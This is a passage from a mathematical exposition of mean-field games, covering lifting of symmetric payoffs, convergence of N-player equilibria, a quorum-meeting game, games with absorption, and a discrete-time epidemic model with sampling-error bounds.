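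The choice of extension mattered for the six drivers, but it does not matter in the limit. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, every distribution is within 1/(2N) of one that N sellers can form. To construct that one, we divide the population, ordered by output, into N equal slices and replace each slice with one seller at the middle of its range. Two extensions with Lipschitz constant L therefore differ by at most L/N. The limit also keeps features that an extension can destroy for one finite game. If prices fall or stay level as output rises on every grid, the same holds under U. Strict inequalities may not carry over, because the difference can shrink to zero as N grows.

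### How weak each player's influence must be

The second assumption is about distributions, but there is a simple test that looks at one player at a time. If Q is an interval, the bound of C/N on each derivative, which Cardaliaguet states without proof, is enough, provided that C is the same for all N. The proof needs a fact about transport distance that Blanchet and Carlier (2014), in *From Nash to Cournot-Nash equilibria via the Monge-Kantorovich problem*, use in their work on limits of games. For two groups of N players,

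d₁(m_X, m_Y) = min over reorderings σ of (1/N) Σ |xⱼ − y_σ(j)|.

Some pairing of the players always turns one group's distribution into the other's with the smallest average change, and splitting a player's share between several destinations cannot reduce it further. For example, suppose three sellers produce 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and three others produce 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. Pairing them from lowest to highest gives three differences of 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. Pairing them in the order listed would give an average difference of 0.43.

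Reordering Y leaves u_N(Y) unchanged, so we can choose the order that minimizes the total distance between matched outputs in X and Y. If we then move each player in a straight line from xⱼ to the matching output in Y, u_N changes by at most C/N times the total distance moved. That total is N·d₁(m_X, m_Y), so u_N changes by at most C·d₁(m_X, m_Y), and ω(r) = Cr is a modulus for every N.

In the market, raising one seller's output by a small amount lowers the price by 1/N of that amount, so C = 1 works. *Performance bounds for the mean-field limit of constrained dynamics* (Herty and Zanella, 2018) verifies the assumptions for a cost of half the squared average position, whose derivative with respect to one position is the average divided by N. The same factor appears for any smooth function U of the distribution, since the derivative of U(m_X) with respect to xᵢ is exactly 1/N times a derivative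 of U that does not involve N. *Large deviations for mean field particle systems via analysis on spaces* (Pesce, 2026) uses this formula for particles that interact through their distribution.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The square root, now of average output, still has one modulus of continuity for every N, although a single seller can change it by 1/√N. By contrast, one seller changes sin(√N · average output) by at most about 1/√N, but for large N this function swings between −1 and 1 within any small range of averages, so no subsequence has a continuous limit. Unlike the square root, which is steep only near zero output, the sine is steep at all levels of output, and the small effects of many sellers add up when they move together.

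The maximum of the outputs fails more simply. Its natural limit U(m) is the highest output in the support of m, the set of outputs around which m places some mass. On the grids, the maximum equals U(m_X) for every N, so the convergence is uniform in the sense of the theorem, although Cardaliaguet writes that it is not. Only continuity fails. One player out of N can move the maximum from 0 to 1 while hardly changing the distribution, so no continuous function could approximate the maximum for large N.

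Equilibria of the finite games can also converge to a distribution that is not an equilibrium of the continuum game. Suppose the price were 1 minus the largest output. In the continuum game, where no seller can affect the price, the only equilibrium is again for all sellers to produce 1/2. But in the finite game, all sellers producing 1/3 is an equilibrium for every N ≥ 2. A seller who produces more lowers the price, and one who produces less does not raise it, because the others still produce 1/3. Every other common output between 1/3 and 1/2 is an equilibrium for the same reason. The limit of the equilibria at 1/3 is not an equilibrium of the continuum game, because a seller there would respond to the price of 2/3 by producing 2/3.

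### The seller's own output

A seller's payoff is symmetric only in the outputs of the others, so Lions's theorem does not apply to it directly. The repair is to treat the player's own action as a separate argument. Let g_N(x, Y) be the payoff from playing x when the others play Y, and assume one bound and one modulus for all N, this time with

|g_N(x, Y) − g_N(x′, Y′)| ≤ ω(|x − x′|) + ω(d₁(m_Y, m_Y′)).

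The extension keeps x fixed and takes the minimum only over the others' actions:

G_N(x, m) = min over Y in Q^(N−1) of [ g_N(x, Y) + ω(d₁(m_Y, m)) ].

The functions G_N have a common bound and a common modulus of continuity on the compact space of pairs (x, m), so the rest of the proof holds. Herty and Zanella write that the G_N converge, but without a further assumption the argument shows only that a subsequence converges.

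Blanchet and Carlier also let players differ by a type θ, such as a cost level, so the payoff depends on θ as well as on x and the others' distribution. They add ω of the distance between types to the assumption and include the types in the minimum. This covers sellers with different costs, provided the payoffs depend continuously on the type and no seller cares which of the others produces what.

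### Why only a subsequence converges

Suppose the price is 1 minus average output when the number of sellers N is even, and 1 minus half the average output when N is odd. Both rules satisfy Lions's two assumptions with the same bound and modulus. The price converges to 1 − a along even N and to 1 − a/2 along odd N, so the full sequence has no limit. Equilibrium output also alternates, with ten sellers producing 0.476 each, eleven producing 0.647 and twelve producing 0.48. For odd N, each seller's equilibrium output is 2N/(3N + 1).

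The theorem requires only that each game treat similar distributions similarly. The game with eleven sellers need not be related to the game with ten, so the theorem applies even to an artificial market like this one.

One condition that connects the games is consistency under copying, which requires the value to stay the same when each player in a group is replaced by k players with the same action. Copying does not change the empirical distribution. The alternating market violates the condition because copying each of five sellers once gives ten sellers and a different price rule. The second rule for the six drivers also violates it because the payoff from road A depends only on the number of other cars there. The payoff is 0.7 when two of five other drivers take road A, but 0.3 when four of ten do. Under the first rule, which uses the share of other drivers on road A, the payoff is 0.7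 in both cases.

Consistency removes the ambiguity entirely. Take a group X of N players and a group Y of M players. Replace each member of X with M copies and each member of Y with N copies. Both groups now have NM members, and their distributions and values have not changed, so the modulus for NM players gives

|u_N(X) − u_M(Y)| ≤ ω(d₁(m_X, m_Y)).

If X and Y have the same distribution, the right-hand side is 0, so the value depends only on the distribution, not on the size of the group. Together, the u_N therefore define a single function, with modulus ω, on the distributions that finite groups can form. These distributions come arbitrarily close to any other, so the function has exactly one continuous extension U to all distributions. It satisfies u_N(X) = U(m_X) for every N, with no error and no need for a subsequence.

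A weaker condition is often enough, namely that copying changes the values for N players by at most ε_N, however many copies one makes, and that ε_N tends to 0. The same comparison then holds with ε_N + ε_M added on the right. Letting M grow along a convergent subsequence, with m_Y approaching m_X, gives |u_N(X) − U(m_X)| ≤ ε_N, so the whole sequence converges and ε_N bounds the error. In the market, the payoff is exactly consistent as a function of a seller's own output and the distribution of all N outputs, but only consistent up to 1/N as a function of the other sellers' distribution. This is because copying the others reduces the weight of the seller's own output in the average.

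### The Hewitt–Savage theorem

Lions's theorem for functions has an older counterpart for probabilities, which Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved in 1955. It applies to any infinite sequence of random outputs whose joint probabilities stay the same when finitely many of the outputs are reordered. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first drew a distribution p at random and then drew every output independently from p. The law π of the random distribution p is unique.

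The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If a coin toss decides which of two sellers produces 1 and which produces 0, the sellers are interchangeable, but their outputs are negatively correlated. Independent draws from a common p cannot produce this negative correlation.

Golse (2013), in *On the Dynamics of Large Particle Systems in the Mean Field Limit*, calls the two theorems dual to each other and sketches a short proof of the older one, by Lions. For a continuous function U of distributions, let L(U) be the limit, as N grows, of the average value of U(m_X), where X consists of the first N outputs. The first step is to show that this limit exists when U(m) is the average value of a continuous function φ whose k arguments are outputs drawn independently from m. Drawing k times from m_X means picking k of the N outputs with replacement. The probability of picking the same one twice is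 at most k(k − 1)/(2N), which goes to 0 as N grows. If the picks are all different, then by symmetry they have the same joint probabilities as the first k outputs, so L(U) is the average value of φ at the first k outputs.

Sums of such functions act like polynomials and can approximate any continuous U arbitrarily closely, so L(U) exists for every continuous U. L is linear, L(U) is nonnegative whenever U is, and L(U) equals 1 when U is constantly 1. By a standard theorem, L(U) is then the average of U under some probability law, and this law is π.

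So in a large game, interchangeable players do not necessarily form a predictable population. If all sellers act on the same weather forecast, p can remain random however many sellers there are. But in a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, the players randomise independently, which makes the next results possible.

### What happens to the equilibria

Suppose that for each N the players are in a pure-strategy equilibrium, and that F_N, the payoff as a function of a player's own action and the distribution of the others' actions, converges uniformly to a continuous F. The empirical distributions of the equilibria have a convergent subsequence because the space of distributions is compact. The limit m of any such subsequence is a mean-field equilibrium.

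The proof uses the fact that leaving one player out of the empirical distribution moves it by at most diam(Q)/N, where diam(Q) is the largest distance between two actions. Each player's action is best against the distribution of the others, so its payoff against the distribution of all N players is within 2ω(diam(Q)/N) of the best possible. Averaging this over the players and letting N grow shows that the average payoff under m is at least as high as the payoff of any action against m. So m places all its mass on actions that are best against m.

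Cardaliaguet proves this for games in which F_N is the same function for every N. The market is not quite such a game, because of the term x(x − a)/N. Blanchet and Carlier's version allows F_N to vary with N and also allows different types. With different types, the limit is a joint distribution of types and actions, called a Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Suppose half of the sellers have the cost x²/2 and the other half the cost x². In the continuum, each seller in the first half produces 1 − a and each seller in the second half produces (1 − a)/2, so a = 3/7 and the outputs are 4/7 and 2/7, or about 0.571 and 0.286. With ten sellers, the equilibrium outputs are 0.537 and 0.281.

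Many games have no equilibrium without randomising, so Cardaliaguet also treats symmetric mixed equilibria, assuming that F is Lipschitz. Let π_N be the mixed strategy that everyone uses in the game with N players, and let m be the limit of a subsequence of these strategies. If the other N − 1 players switch from π_N to m, each switch changes a player's expected payoff by at most L·d₁(π_N, m)/(N − 1), where L is the Lipschitz constant. Together the switches change it by at most L·d₁(π_N, m), which tends to 0 along the subsequence. When the others draw their actions independently from m, their empirical distribution approaches m by the law of large numbers, so the expected payoff of each action x approaches F(x, m), uniformly in x. The equilibrium inequalities therefore carry over to the limit. Since every such N-player game has a symmetric mixed equilibrium, the argument also proves that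 the continuum game has an equilibrium.

The converse uses the same estimate. If m is a mean-field equilibrium and N is large enough, the expected payoff of every action x against others who play m is within ε/2 of F(x, m). No action is better than m in the continuum game, so none is better by more than ε in the N-player game.

How large N must be depends on the rate of convergence in the law of large numbers. For actions between 0 and 1, the average transport distance between the empirical distribution of n independent draws and its source is at most 1/(2√n), so the gain from deviating is at most L/√(N − 1). The guarantee can be much weaker in higher dimensions. Golse quotes a general bound for d-dimensional draws that shrinks only like N^(−1/(d+4)), so in ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 16,000 times as many players.

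The market has no randomness to average out, so the payoff difference of 1/N is enough to guarantee that the gain from abandoning 1/2 is at most 2/N. With ten sellers this bound is 0.2, about 200 times the actual gain of 0.00104. The bound is loose because the general argument allows for payoffs that change as unfavourably as possible from one action to another, and does not use the parabola.

### When the limit is unique

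If the continuum game has only one equilibrium, the whole sequence of finite-game equilibria converges to it, not just a subsequence. Otherwise, infinitely many of them would stay at least some fixed distance away from it. A subsequence of these would converge, and its limit would be a second equilibrium.

The monotonicity condition guarantees uniqueness when it holds strictly. For the market, where outputs form a continuum and the sum over actions becomes an integral, the expression in the condition is

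∫ [F(x, m) − F(x, m′)] d(m − m′)(x) = −(a − a′)²,

where a and a′ are the means of m and m′. This is never positive, but it is 0 whenever the means are equal. For example, m might have everyone producing 1/2, and m′ half of the sellers producing 0 and the other half 1. The market thus fails the strict condition, although its equilibrium is unique.

A weak version of the condition, which allows the integral to be 0, is enough for uniqueness if there is always a single best action. As in the earlier uniqueness argument, the integral for two equilibria m and m′ is the sum of the two losses from switching, so it cannot be negative. The weak condition also rules out a positive value, so both losses are 0 and m′ does as well as m against m. Since only one action is best against m, both m and m′ put all their mass on it and are equal.

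The market's equilibrium is also easy to compute. Cardaliaguet describes games in which F is the derivative, with respect to the distribution, of a single function Φ, so that one can find an equilibrium by optimising Φ. For the market, Φ(m) is the average of x − x²/2 under m, minus a²/2, where a is the mean of m. For a given a, Φ is largest when every seller produces a. Its value is then a − a², which is largest at a = 1/2, so every seller produces 1/2 in equilibrium. The sellers thus act as if they were jointly maximising Φ rather than their average profit, which is a − 3a²/2 when they all produce a and is largest at a = 1/3.

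Cardaliaguet's doubt that many applications combine continuity with strict monotonicity seems too pessimistic. Suppose sellers choose where to place a product on a line from 0 to 1, and lose sales to rivals with similar products:

F(x, m) = v(x) − average of exp(−(x − y)²) over y drawn from m,

where v(x) is a continuous function that gives the value of position x without rivals. The exponential is an example of a kernel, a measure of similarity of the kind that Fiedler and colleagues study. It belongs to the kernels that they call characteristic, for which two different populations never have the same average similarity to every x. For such a kernel the integral in the monotonicity condition is strictly negative whenever m and m′ differ. The payoff is also Lipschitz in the distribution, so this game has exactly one mean-field equilibrium, and all the convergence results above apply to it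 if v is Lipschitz too.

Cardaliaguet's example of strict monotonicity is a cost that increases with the density of the population exactly at x, so only rivals at the same spot matter, not those right beside it. Distributions without a density get an infinite cost. These include every distribution that a finite group can form, since each of its members sits on a single point. Blanchet and Carlier note that such congestion costs are natural in applications, but too irregular for the standard existence theorem. Connecting them with a finite game would require spreading each player over a small neighbourhood that shrinks as the number of players grows.

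## A meeting that starts when three quarters have arrived: payoffs with a threshold

A committee calls a meeting for a scheduled time, which we count as time 0, but starts it only when three quarters of the people invited have arrived. Person i picks a time tᵢ to aim for. Traffic and other accidents shift the actual arrival to Xᵢ = tᵢ + σεᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables and σ measures the size of the accidents. If the meeting starts at time T, person i bears the cost

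A·max(Xᵢ, 0) + B·max(Xᵢ − T, 0) + C·max(T − Xᵢ, 0).

Here A is the cost per minute of a reputation for lateness, B the cost per minute of missing the beginning, and C the cost per minute of waiting for others.

Olivier Guéant, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions devised this game, which is now a common first example of a mean-field game. Vasiliadis (2019), in *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods*, also lets σ vary from person to person. In the version below, σ is the same for everyone, and the organisers never start the meeting before time 0.

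### The start time as a quantile

The start time depends on the arrival times but not on who arrives at each one, so it is a symmetric function of them. Apart from the rule about time 0, population lifting turns it into the 75% quantile of the empirical distribution of arrivals, which is the earliest time by which at least three quarters have arrived. The six drivers' table had to be extended to new distributions, but this formula is already defined at every population distribution. The difficulty is that a small change in the distribution can make the formula's value jump.

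In a group of 4k people, 3k − 1 arrive at time 0 and k + 1 at time 10. The quorum is 3k, so the meeting starts at time 10. If one of the late people arrives at time 0 instead, the meeting starts at time 0. With 1,000 people, this change moves the distribution of arrivals by only 0.01 minutes in transport distance, but the start by ten minutes. The jump is just as large for every k, so no single modulus of continuity works for all N, and Lions's theorem does not apply.

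The quantile can jump, as the maximum of the sellers' outputs did, but only at distributions with a gap in arrivals exactly at the 75% mark, such as three quarters of the people arriving at 0 and the rest at 10. It is continuous everywhere else, so the continuum game makes sense if the population stays away from these distributions.

### How noise repairs the lift

Let F(s) and G(s) be the shares of two populations that have arrived by time s, with |F(s) − G(s)| ≤ δ at every s. Let q be the 75% quantile of F, and suppose that the density of F is above c per minute within δ/c minutes of q. At time q + δ/c, F is at least 0.75 + δ, so G is at least 0.75 and the second population has its quorum. Before q − δ/c, F is below 0.75 − δ, so G is below 0.75. The two quantiles therefore differ by at most δ/c.

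If everyone aims for the same time and arrival times vary normally with standard deviation σ, the density of arrivals at the 75% quantile is 0.318/σ. For N people, the share who have arrived by that moment has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25/N), which is 0.0137 for 1,000 people. Dividing this by the density gives a typical error in the start time of about 0.043σ, or 26 seconds if σ is ten minutes.

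A single person has even less effect on the start time. By changing their own arrival time, they can move it at most from one of the other people's arrivals to the next. With 1,000 people, arrivals near the quantile are about two seconds apart on average. The influence of one player, defined as the largest possible change, is still as big as in the example with the gap, but noise makes such gaps extremely unlikely.

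### The equilibrium

Suppose a person expects the meeting to start at T. Aiming slightly later costs A if the person arrives after time 0 and B if the person arrives after T, but saves C if the person arrives before T. At the best target these effects balance:

A·P(X > 0) + B·P(X > T) = C·P(X < T).

The left side rises with the target and the right side falls, so there is exactly one best target, and it changes continuously with T. If everyone uses it, the meeting starts at time 0 or 0.674σ after the target, whichever is later. T is an equilibrium if this start time equals T.

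If the organisers also set a latest possible start, the map from expected to actual start times is continuous and takes an interval to itself, so it has a fixed point. This fixed point is unique because the reputation cost stays tied to the schedule, so when T moves back by a minute, the best target moves back by less than a minute.

When the meeting starts after time 0 but before the latest start, a quarter of the people miss the beginning, so the balance becomes A·P(X > 0) = (3C − B)/4. If A, B and C are equal, half of the people arrive after time 0. Everyone therefore aims for the scheduled time, and if σ is ten minutes, the meeting starts about 6 minutes 45 seconds late. If A and B are 1 but C is 2, P(X > 0) would have to be 5/4, which is impossible. Everyone then wants to arrive after most of the others, and without a latest start there is no equilibrium.

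This game violates the monotonicity condition, since being late becomes more attractive when the others arrive later. Its equilibrium is unique only because of the noise and the reputation cost. Without noise, if C exceeds A, any common arrival time after 0 is an equilibrium, because coming a minute before everyone else would reduce the reputation cost by A but increase the waiting cost by C.

The mean-field equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium for N people. An error of one minute in T changes anyone's cost by at most the larger of B and C. With 1,000 people, A = B = C = 1 and σ at ten minutes, the average error is about 0.34 minutes, so nobody can reduce their expected cost of 13.7 by more than about 0.7 by deviating. The real gain should be much smaller, because the meeting starts slightly early about as often as slightly late.

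Foguen Tchuendom, Firoozi and Breton (2025), in *Ranking Quantilized Mean-Field Games with an Application to Early-Stage Venture Investments*, prove a bound of this kind for a game that unfolds over time. Start-ups compete for funding that goes to those at or above the α-quantile of final values. Each pays for its effort and for the squared distance between its own final value and the quantile. The game has exactly one equilibrium of the continuum type they construct, and its strategies are an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order

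√(α(1 − α)/N) / p,

where p is the density of final values at the quantile. This is the expression that gave 0.043σ for the meeting. For a normal distribution it is almost three times as large at a 99% threshold as at 75%, because so few players finish near the cut-off.

The squared distance penalises a start-up for finishing above the cut-off as well as below it, which is unnatural in a race. Foguen Tchuendom and colleagues also study start-ups that only want to reach or exceed the quantile. The two versions give similar results in their numerical experiments, but for the second, more natural version they leave open whether a unique equilibrium exists and whether it is approximately an equilibrium of the finite game. General theorems are hard to obtain because, according to *Quantile-based Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2017), the inverse nature of the quantile means that earlier methods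 for proving existence and uniqueness work only under very strong assumptions.

### Costs that depend on the density at a point

Suppose people also dislike crowding at the door, so their payoff depends on the density of arrivals at the moment they arrive. As with the sellers who mind only rivals at exactly the same spot, the continuum game is easy to write down, but the arrival times of a finite group have no density, so the payoff is undefined in the finite game.

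The usual way to spread each player over a small neighbourhood is to use a bump of width ε and define the density at x as

(1/N) Σⱼ ε^(−d) V((x − xⱼ)/ε),

where d is the dimension of the space and V is a fixed probability density. Among 1,000 people who aim for the same time with σ at ten minutes, about 40 arrive within the busiest minute, and random variation in this number is about 15%. A window of one second contains less than one person on average, so the count there is almost pure chance. A window of ten minutes reduces the random error to 4%, but it averages over quieter moments and so understates the peak by about 4%.

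The neighbourhood must therefore shrink as N grows, but slowly enough that the number of people in it, of order Nε^d, still tends to infinity. Each player's influence then fades, because one player changes the estimated density by at most a constant divided by Nε^d. This condition does not give a modulus of continuity that holds for all N, because if many players stand at the same spot, the estimate grows without limit as ε shrinks. Here too, noise helps by spreading the players out.

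Games of this kind have *moderate interactions*. Flandoli, Ghio and Livieri (2021), in *N-Player Games and Mean Field Games of Moderate Interactions*, set ε = N^(−β/d), which leaves each player with about N^(1−β) neighbours. At β = 0 the neighbourhood does not shrink and the game is an ordinary mean-field game, while at β = 1 only a few nearest neighbours matter. They assume that β lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, that independent noise moves every player, and that the density affects motion and running costs in a bounded and Lipschitz way. Under these and some technical conditions, they prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists and that its strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error tends to 0. They prove uniqueness only for short time horizons, because the density affects players' motion as well as their costs.

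Djete (2026), in *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise*, requires only that ε → 0 and Nε^d → ∞, which allows every β between 0 and 1, but the noise must act in every direction. Djete also proves that limits of approximate Nash equilibria of the finite games are mean-field equilibria, possibly with randomised actions, and conversely that every such mean-field equilibrium is a limit of approximate Nash equilibria of the finite games.

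An earlier theorem gives a rate of convergence, but only for neighbourhoods that hardly shrink as the number of players grows. *The convergence problem in mean field games with local coupling* (Cardaliaguet, 2016) assumes that space is periodic and that the cost rises strictly with the density. In its main example, the neighbourhood size is ε = (ln N)^(−β), with β below 1/(6d(2d + 15)). On a circle of length 1, β must be below 1/102, so ε is still above 0.97 with a million players. The bound on the error also shrinks slowly, like a power of 1/ln N. The theorem therefore establishes that the limit is correct, but it gives little information about groups of realistic size.

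### Players who leave at a boundary

In other games players drop out, as firms do when they go bankrupt. *N-Player Games and Mean-Field Games with Absorption* (Campi and Fischer, 2018) studies players who leave the game when they first reach the boundary of a region. Those who remain respond to the distribution of the players still present.

A player whose path just touches the boundary is out, even if a tiny change in the path would have kept that player in. Two nearly identical populations can therefore have quite different survivors. Noise removes this problem because a path with random shocks in every direction almost surely crosses a smooth boundary immediately after touching it, and paths close enough to that one cross at nearly the same time.

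Campi and Fischer therefore assume noise in every direction, bounded costs and motion, and a bounded region with a smooth boundary. They prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists. They also prove that its strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium for large N, provided that a player's action almost always depends continuously on the player's path.

The counterexample without noise lasts two units of time. Independent coin tosses give each player a starting position of 1 or −1 and a label of 1 or −1. Each player chooses a speed between −1 and 1, and the game subtracts a drag equal to the absolute value of the average label, capped at 1/4. The boundary moves, and a player can reach it only by starting at 1 and running at full speed without drag. The path then just touches the boundary at time 1. Leaving costs 2⅙, and staying to the end costs 3 plus a sixth of the final position.

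In the continuum the labels average exactly 0, so there is no drag, and everyone who starts at 1 runs for the exit. An odd number of labels cannot average 0, and even the slightest drag makes all the runners miss the exit and finish further in the costly direction than if they had never tried. A player who always heads the other way saves 1/3 after starting at 1 and nothing after starting at −1, so the average saving is 1/6 for every odd N. Campi and Fischer state only that it is at least 1/12. With an even number of players the labels can balance, but the probability that they do is only 8% for 100 players and tends to 0 as the number grows. In the canteen example it did no harm that 101 people cannot split in half, but an odd number matters here because the continuum equilibrium lies exactly on a jump.

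Campi and Fischer divide by the number of survivors, so if only three of 1,000 players remain, each makes up a third of the distribution. Campi, Ghio and Livieri (2019), in *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions*, divide by the original number instead. Each survivor always counts for 1/1,000, and the total mass of the distribution falls below one as players leave. The share who have left can also affect the survivors, as when some banks' defaults weaken the others. Campi, Ghio and Livieri again assume noise in every direction, but they allow costs and motion to grow linearly. They prove that equilibria exist and that these give approximate Nash equilibria of the finite game, with an error that vanishes as the number of players grows.

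These results start from an equilibrium of the continuum game. Cardaliaguet, Jackson and Souganidis (2025), in *Mean Field Control with Absorption*, point out that work on games with exit had not treated the convergence problem, that is, whether equilibria of the finite games approach those of the continuum game. They prove convergence when a single planner controls everyone: the lowest achievable cost for N particles approaches that of the continuum, uniformly over their positions and how many of them remain. The question remains open for games, because a game can have several equilibria while a planner's problem has only one optimal value.

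## An epidemic among many agents: lifting the rules of motion

The drivers, sellers and committee members each chose once, but people in an epidemic choose repeatedly, and their choices today change who is healthy tomorrow. A continuum version of such a game needs lifted rules of motion as well as lifted payoffs.

Suppose N agents are each healthy or infected, and in every round each agent either goes out or stays home. A healthy agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.8y, where y is the infected share of the population, and one who stays home cannot catch it. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 either way. Each round of infection costs an agent 1, and each round at home costs w. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) uses this model as a standard example, with general parameters in place of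 0.8 and 0.3.

### Lifting the transition probabilities

With 100 named agents, the probability that one of them is infected tomorrow depends on that agent's state and action and on a list of the other agents' states. Reordering the list doesn't change this probability, so the argument for the drivers' payoffs applies to each probability separately. The result is P(s′ | s, a, m), the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a when the population distribution is m.

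For 100 agents, these probabilities are defined only on the grid, where y is a multiple of 0.01. In a one-round game, an analyst interested only in grid points would not need an extension. Here one is needed because a continuum that starts at a grid point soon leaves the grid. From y = 0.2 it moves to 0.268, as the next calculation shows, and 100 agents cannot form that share. The formula 0.8y is already defined at 0.268, but a table of probabilities would need one of the extensions described for the six drivers.

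The information m must contain depends on how the disease spreads. In the model above, an infected agent at home is as contagious as one who goes out. If only infected agents who go out could infect others, the probabilities would depend on how many agents are both infected and out, and m would have to be a distribution over state-action pairs. Yardim and He define their lifted rules on such distributions. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) uses distributions over states alone, which are enough for this epidemic.

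### The population update operator

Let π(a | s) be the probability that an agent in state s takes action a. If everyone in the continuum uses π, the next population distribution is

Γ(m, π)(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ m(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, m).

This is the *population update operator*. The distribution m appears in it twice, as the weights m(s) and as an argument of P. If P did not depend on m, the update would multiply m by a fixed matrix.

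If everyone always goes out, seven tenths of the infected stay infected and a fraction 0.8y of the healthy join them, so the next infected share is

0.7y + 0.8y(1 − y) = 1.5y − 0.8y².

Starting at 0.2, the share rises to 0.268, then to about 0.345 and 0.422. It levels off at 0.625, where new infections balance recoveries.

### Equilibrium over a finite horizon

A *policy* π = (π₀, …, π_{H−1}) gives one such rule for each of H rounds. If everyone uses π, the population follows the path m₀, m₁ = Γ(m₀, π₀), m₂ = Γ(m₁, π₁) and so on. The representative player then faces an ordinary decision problem whose payoffs and transition probabilities depend on this path. The policy π is a *mean-field equilibrium* if no other policy gives this player a higher expected total payoff, given the path that π produces.

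In an example with three rounds, the epidemic starts at y = 0.2 and the penalty for staying home is w = 0.245. Infected agents always go out, because staying home is penalized and does not speed up their recovery. In the last round everyone goes out, because a new infection would come too late to matter.

If all healthy agents go out in the first round, y is 0.268 in the second. A healthy agent who goes out then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.268 = 0.214, which is less than 0.245, so everyone goes out again. An agent who is already infected in the second round has an expected cost of 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Catching the disease in the first round therefore adds 1.7 − 0.214 = 1.486 to an agent's expected cost. The risk of catching it is 0.16, so going out in the first round has an expected cost of 0.16 × 1.486 = 0.238. This is less than 0.245, so going out is a best response.

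If all the healthy stay home in the first round instead, y falls to 0.14. The risk in the second round now adds only 0.112 to the expected cost, so an early infection adds an extra 1.588. Going out in the first round then has an expected cost of 0.254, which is more than 0.245, so staying home is also a best response to itself. In a third equilibrium, about 55% of the healthy go out in the first round. There are multiple equilibria because when others spread the disease, an agent who avoids it now is more likely to catch it later anyway, so caution is worth less.

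### Why an equilibrium exists

Guo and Laurière state that an equilibrium exists whenever the lifted transition probabilities and rewards are continuous in the population distribution. The proof consists of showing that some policy is a best response to itself.

A policy π determines a path of distributions. Each distribution is a continuous function of the one before it, so the path changes continuously with π. Given the path, we can calculate the value of every action in every state by working backwards from the final round, and these values also change continuously with π. Let B(π) be the set of policies that, in every round and every state, choose only among the actions with the highest value.

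B(π) is never empty, and it is convex because any mixture of two policies in it also uses only best actions. The map B also has a closed graph. If an action is strictly worse than another against the path of π, it remains strictly worse against the paths of all policies close enough to π. Best responses to those policies therefore do not use it, and neither does any limit of those best responses. Since the set of policies is compact and convex, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some policy π lies in B(π), and that policy is an equilibrium.

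Convexity requires B(π) to be optimal in every state. A policy can be optimal overall and still prescribe a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches. Mixing it with a policy that does reach that state could produce a suboptimal policy.

Brouwer's theorem would not be enough, because it deals with single-valued functions. In the three-round epidemic, the best response in the first round is to stay home if fewer than 55.4% of the other healthy agents go out, and to go out if more do. At the threshold every mixture of the two is a best response, and these mixtures connect staying home to going out. Guo and Laurière also give a theorem based on Banach's fixed-point theorem, which assumes that the best response is always unique and changes smoothly with the population. This theorem covers very few games with finitely many actions. An optimal policy without randomisation always exists, so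 a unique best response cannot randomise and has only finitely many possible values. A continuous function with finitely many possible values on a connected set is constant, so the best response would have to be the same for every population.

Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose there are only two rounds and w is 0.25. Going out is safe if at most half of the population is out, but otherwise infects a healthy agent with probability 0.5. Every healthy agent then wants to go out when at most half are out and to stay home when more than half are, so no policy is a best response to itself. Yardim and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity a minimal assumption for existence, but the proof above needs only continuity.

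A fixed-point theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but not how to find it. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which most experts expect no fast algorithm. This holds even with two rounds and transition probabilities that do not depend on the population. One of their constructions encodes an arbitrary two-player game as a mean-field game. Half of the population starts in a state representing the first player, and half in a state representing the second. In the first round, each agent moves to a state representing one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives that strategy's expected payoff against the other half. In this version, rewards are linear in the distribution and the desired accuracy is part of the input. Fast algorithms therefore need further assumptions,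 such as monotonicity.

### One hundred agents instead of a continuum

With 100 agents of whom exactly 20 are infected, and with everyone going out, the next infected share is random. Each of the 20 stays infected with probability 0.7, and each of the other 80 catches the disease with probability 0.16. The expected share is 0.268, as in the continuum, and the standard deviation is

√(20 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.16 × 0.84) / 100 ≈ 0.039.

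The next round starts from a share that is no longer exactly 0.268, and the group's new random draws add a fresh error. The update multiplies a small error in y by the slope of 1.5y − 0.8y², which is 1.5 − 1.6y. The following table combines the carried-over and fresh errors, treating the update as linear near the continuum path.

| Step | Continuum share after the step | Factor for the error before the step | Standard deviation for 100 agents |
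|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 1.18 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 1.07 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.95 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.490 | 0.83 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 0.543 | 0.72 | 0.072 |
| Many | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

At first the errors grow. Once the infected share passes 0.3125, the factor multiplying old errors is below 1, so the update shrinks them. After four steps, this shrinkage outweighs the new noise. With 10,000 agents, every standard deviation is a tenth as large.

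### How sampling errors travel

The same reasoning gives a bound for any game of this type. Let m̂ₕ be the empirical distribution after h steps and mₕ the continuum's distribution. Given the current states, the players move independently, and the expected next distribution is exactly Γ(m̂ₕ, πₕ). By the triangle inequality,

|m̂ₕ₊₁ − mₕ₊₁| ≤ |m̂ₕ₊₁ − Γ(m̂ₕ, πₕ)| + |Γ(m̂ₕ, πₕ) − Γ(mₕ, πₕ)|.

The first term is the fresh noise. With d states its average in total variation is at most √((d − 1)/N). The second term is at most L·|m̂ₕ − mₕ|, where L is the Lipschitz constant of Γ in the population distribution. If the game starts without error, the average error after h steps is therefore at most

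√((d − 1)/N) · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

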